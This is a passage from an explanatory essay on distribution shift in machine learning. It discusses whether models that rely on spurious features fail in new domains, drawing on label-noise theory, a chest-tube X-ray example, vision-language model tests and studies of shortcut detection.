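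Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture a score of 2, where any positive score is correct, and gives each nuisance feature a weight of 0.1. In a new domain, each nuisance feature falls by 0.3 on average, with independent normal variation of standard deviation 1. With ten such features, the score falls by 0.3 on average and the prediction almost never changes. With 100, the score falls by 3 on average, to −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier gets the picture wrong 84% of the time.

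Sanyal and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. It requires that the weights on the nuisance features are not too small, that the shift tends to push against those weights, and that the original scores are not too far from zero. A model that memorizes noise meets the first condition more easily. More data does not help, because at a fixed error rate a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it in the new domain.

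A positive correlation does not show that models ignore spurious features, because in the image experiments a spurious correlation without label noise did not reverse the line. A reversed line does not prove that a spurious link has changed either, since in the theory nuisance features alone can cause large errors in a new domain.

### Are harmful shifts rare?

ERM could still be the right choice. A large study that Teney and colleagues cite compared accuracy across many data sets and found no case where more accurate models did worse in a new domain because they had overfitted to spurious features. If the shifts in practice resemble those in benchmarks, a feature that helps on average is worth using.

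Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that an average can hide harm to part of the population. Some associations, such as the one between gender and occupation, are so widespread that they appear in both the training and test data. A model that relies on them scores well on both but predicts less accurately for people who do not fit the pattern.

Stanford HAI describes a medical case that shows why the average may be the wrong measure. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs, but many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 900 of them with a tube. A model that detects only tubes finds 900 cases, and a model that relies on the lungs themselves finds, say, 800. The first model does better on the benchmark but misses all 100 untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

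The harm here arises because the patients in the test differ from those for whom doctors would use the model. The link between tubes and collapsed lungs has not changed between hospitals. To find out whether such harm is common, researchers would need a representative sample of real uses, and neither side has one. Benchmarks contain whatever shifts were convenient to collect. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation that researchers prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Those benchmarks are a sensible way to test whether a method removes spurious features, but they cannot show how often the features do harm, because they are chosen to exclude data sets where the features seem harmless.

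If Reddy and colleagues are right that ERM succeeds on tabular data because of hidden confounders, invariant features might not do better on such data even in a better test.

### Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

Vision-language models are trained on huge collections of images and text, which include many more backgrounds than images from a few camera sites. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested these models on their selected subsets without further training. Accuracy on the subsets rose with accuracy in the original training domains, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour slides.

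They warn against treating this result as evidence of robustness. The vision-language models were not trained specifically on either group of images, so both may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of these data sets are public. OODSelect also chose the subsets to expose other models' weaknesses, which vision-language models may not share.

Pretraining also makes methods harder to compare. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) notes that recent methods have greatly improved benchmark results by starting from models pretrained on web data. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the methods and how much from better pretraining.

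Fine-tuning can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, but it can also make the model worse on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on questions about images in which a spurious cue could mislead them. It then tested both on types of cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share of misleading examples in fine-tuning increased, both models did better on the unseen types and worse on ordinary images.

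The improvement on unseen types suggests the models learned something more general than a list of cues to avoid. But they may also have learned a new shortcut, such as distrusting the most obvious answer, which would help on misleading images but hurt on ordinary ones. The researchers suspect shortcuts explain the loss. Both models are small, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the size of the trade-off may be different today.

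In the Civil Comments result, pretraining did not prevent reversals in fine-tuned text models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. Models that detected toxic comments better in the training domains generally did worse on a set of 25,000 comments. Wrong or disputed labels could again be part of the reason, since people often disagree about what is toxic.

Tests on new data sets may not reveal that a language model relies on spurious features. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that these tests show how models will fail in real use. They compare question-answering models' results on such tests with failures documented in earlier research. A model that always picks the name closest to the question's keywords, for example, will pass the test if this usually gives the right answer in both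 the old and the new data set. To expose the shortcut, someone has to know about it and write questions where the nearest name is wrong.
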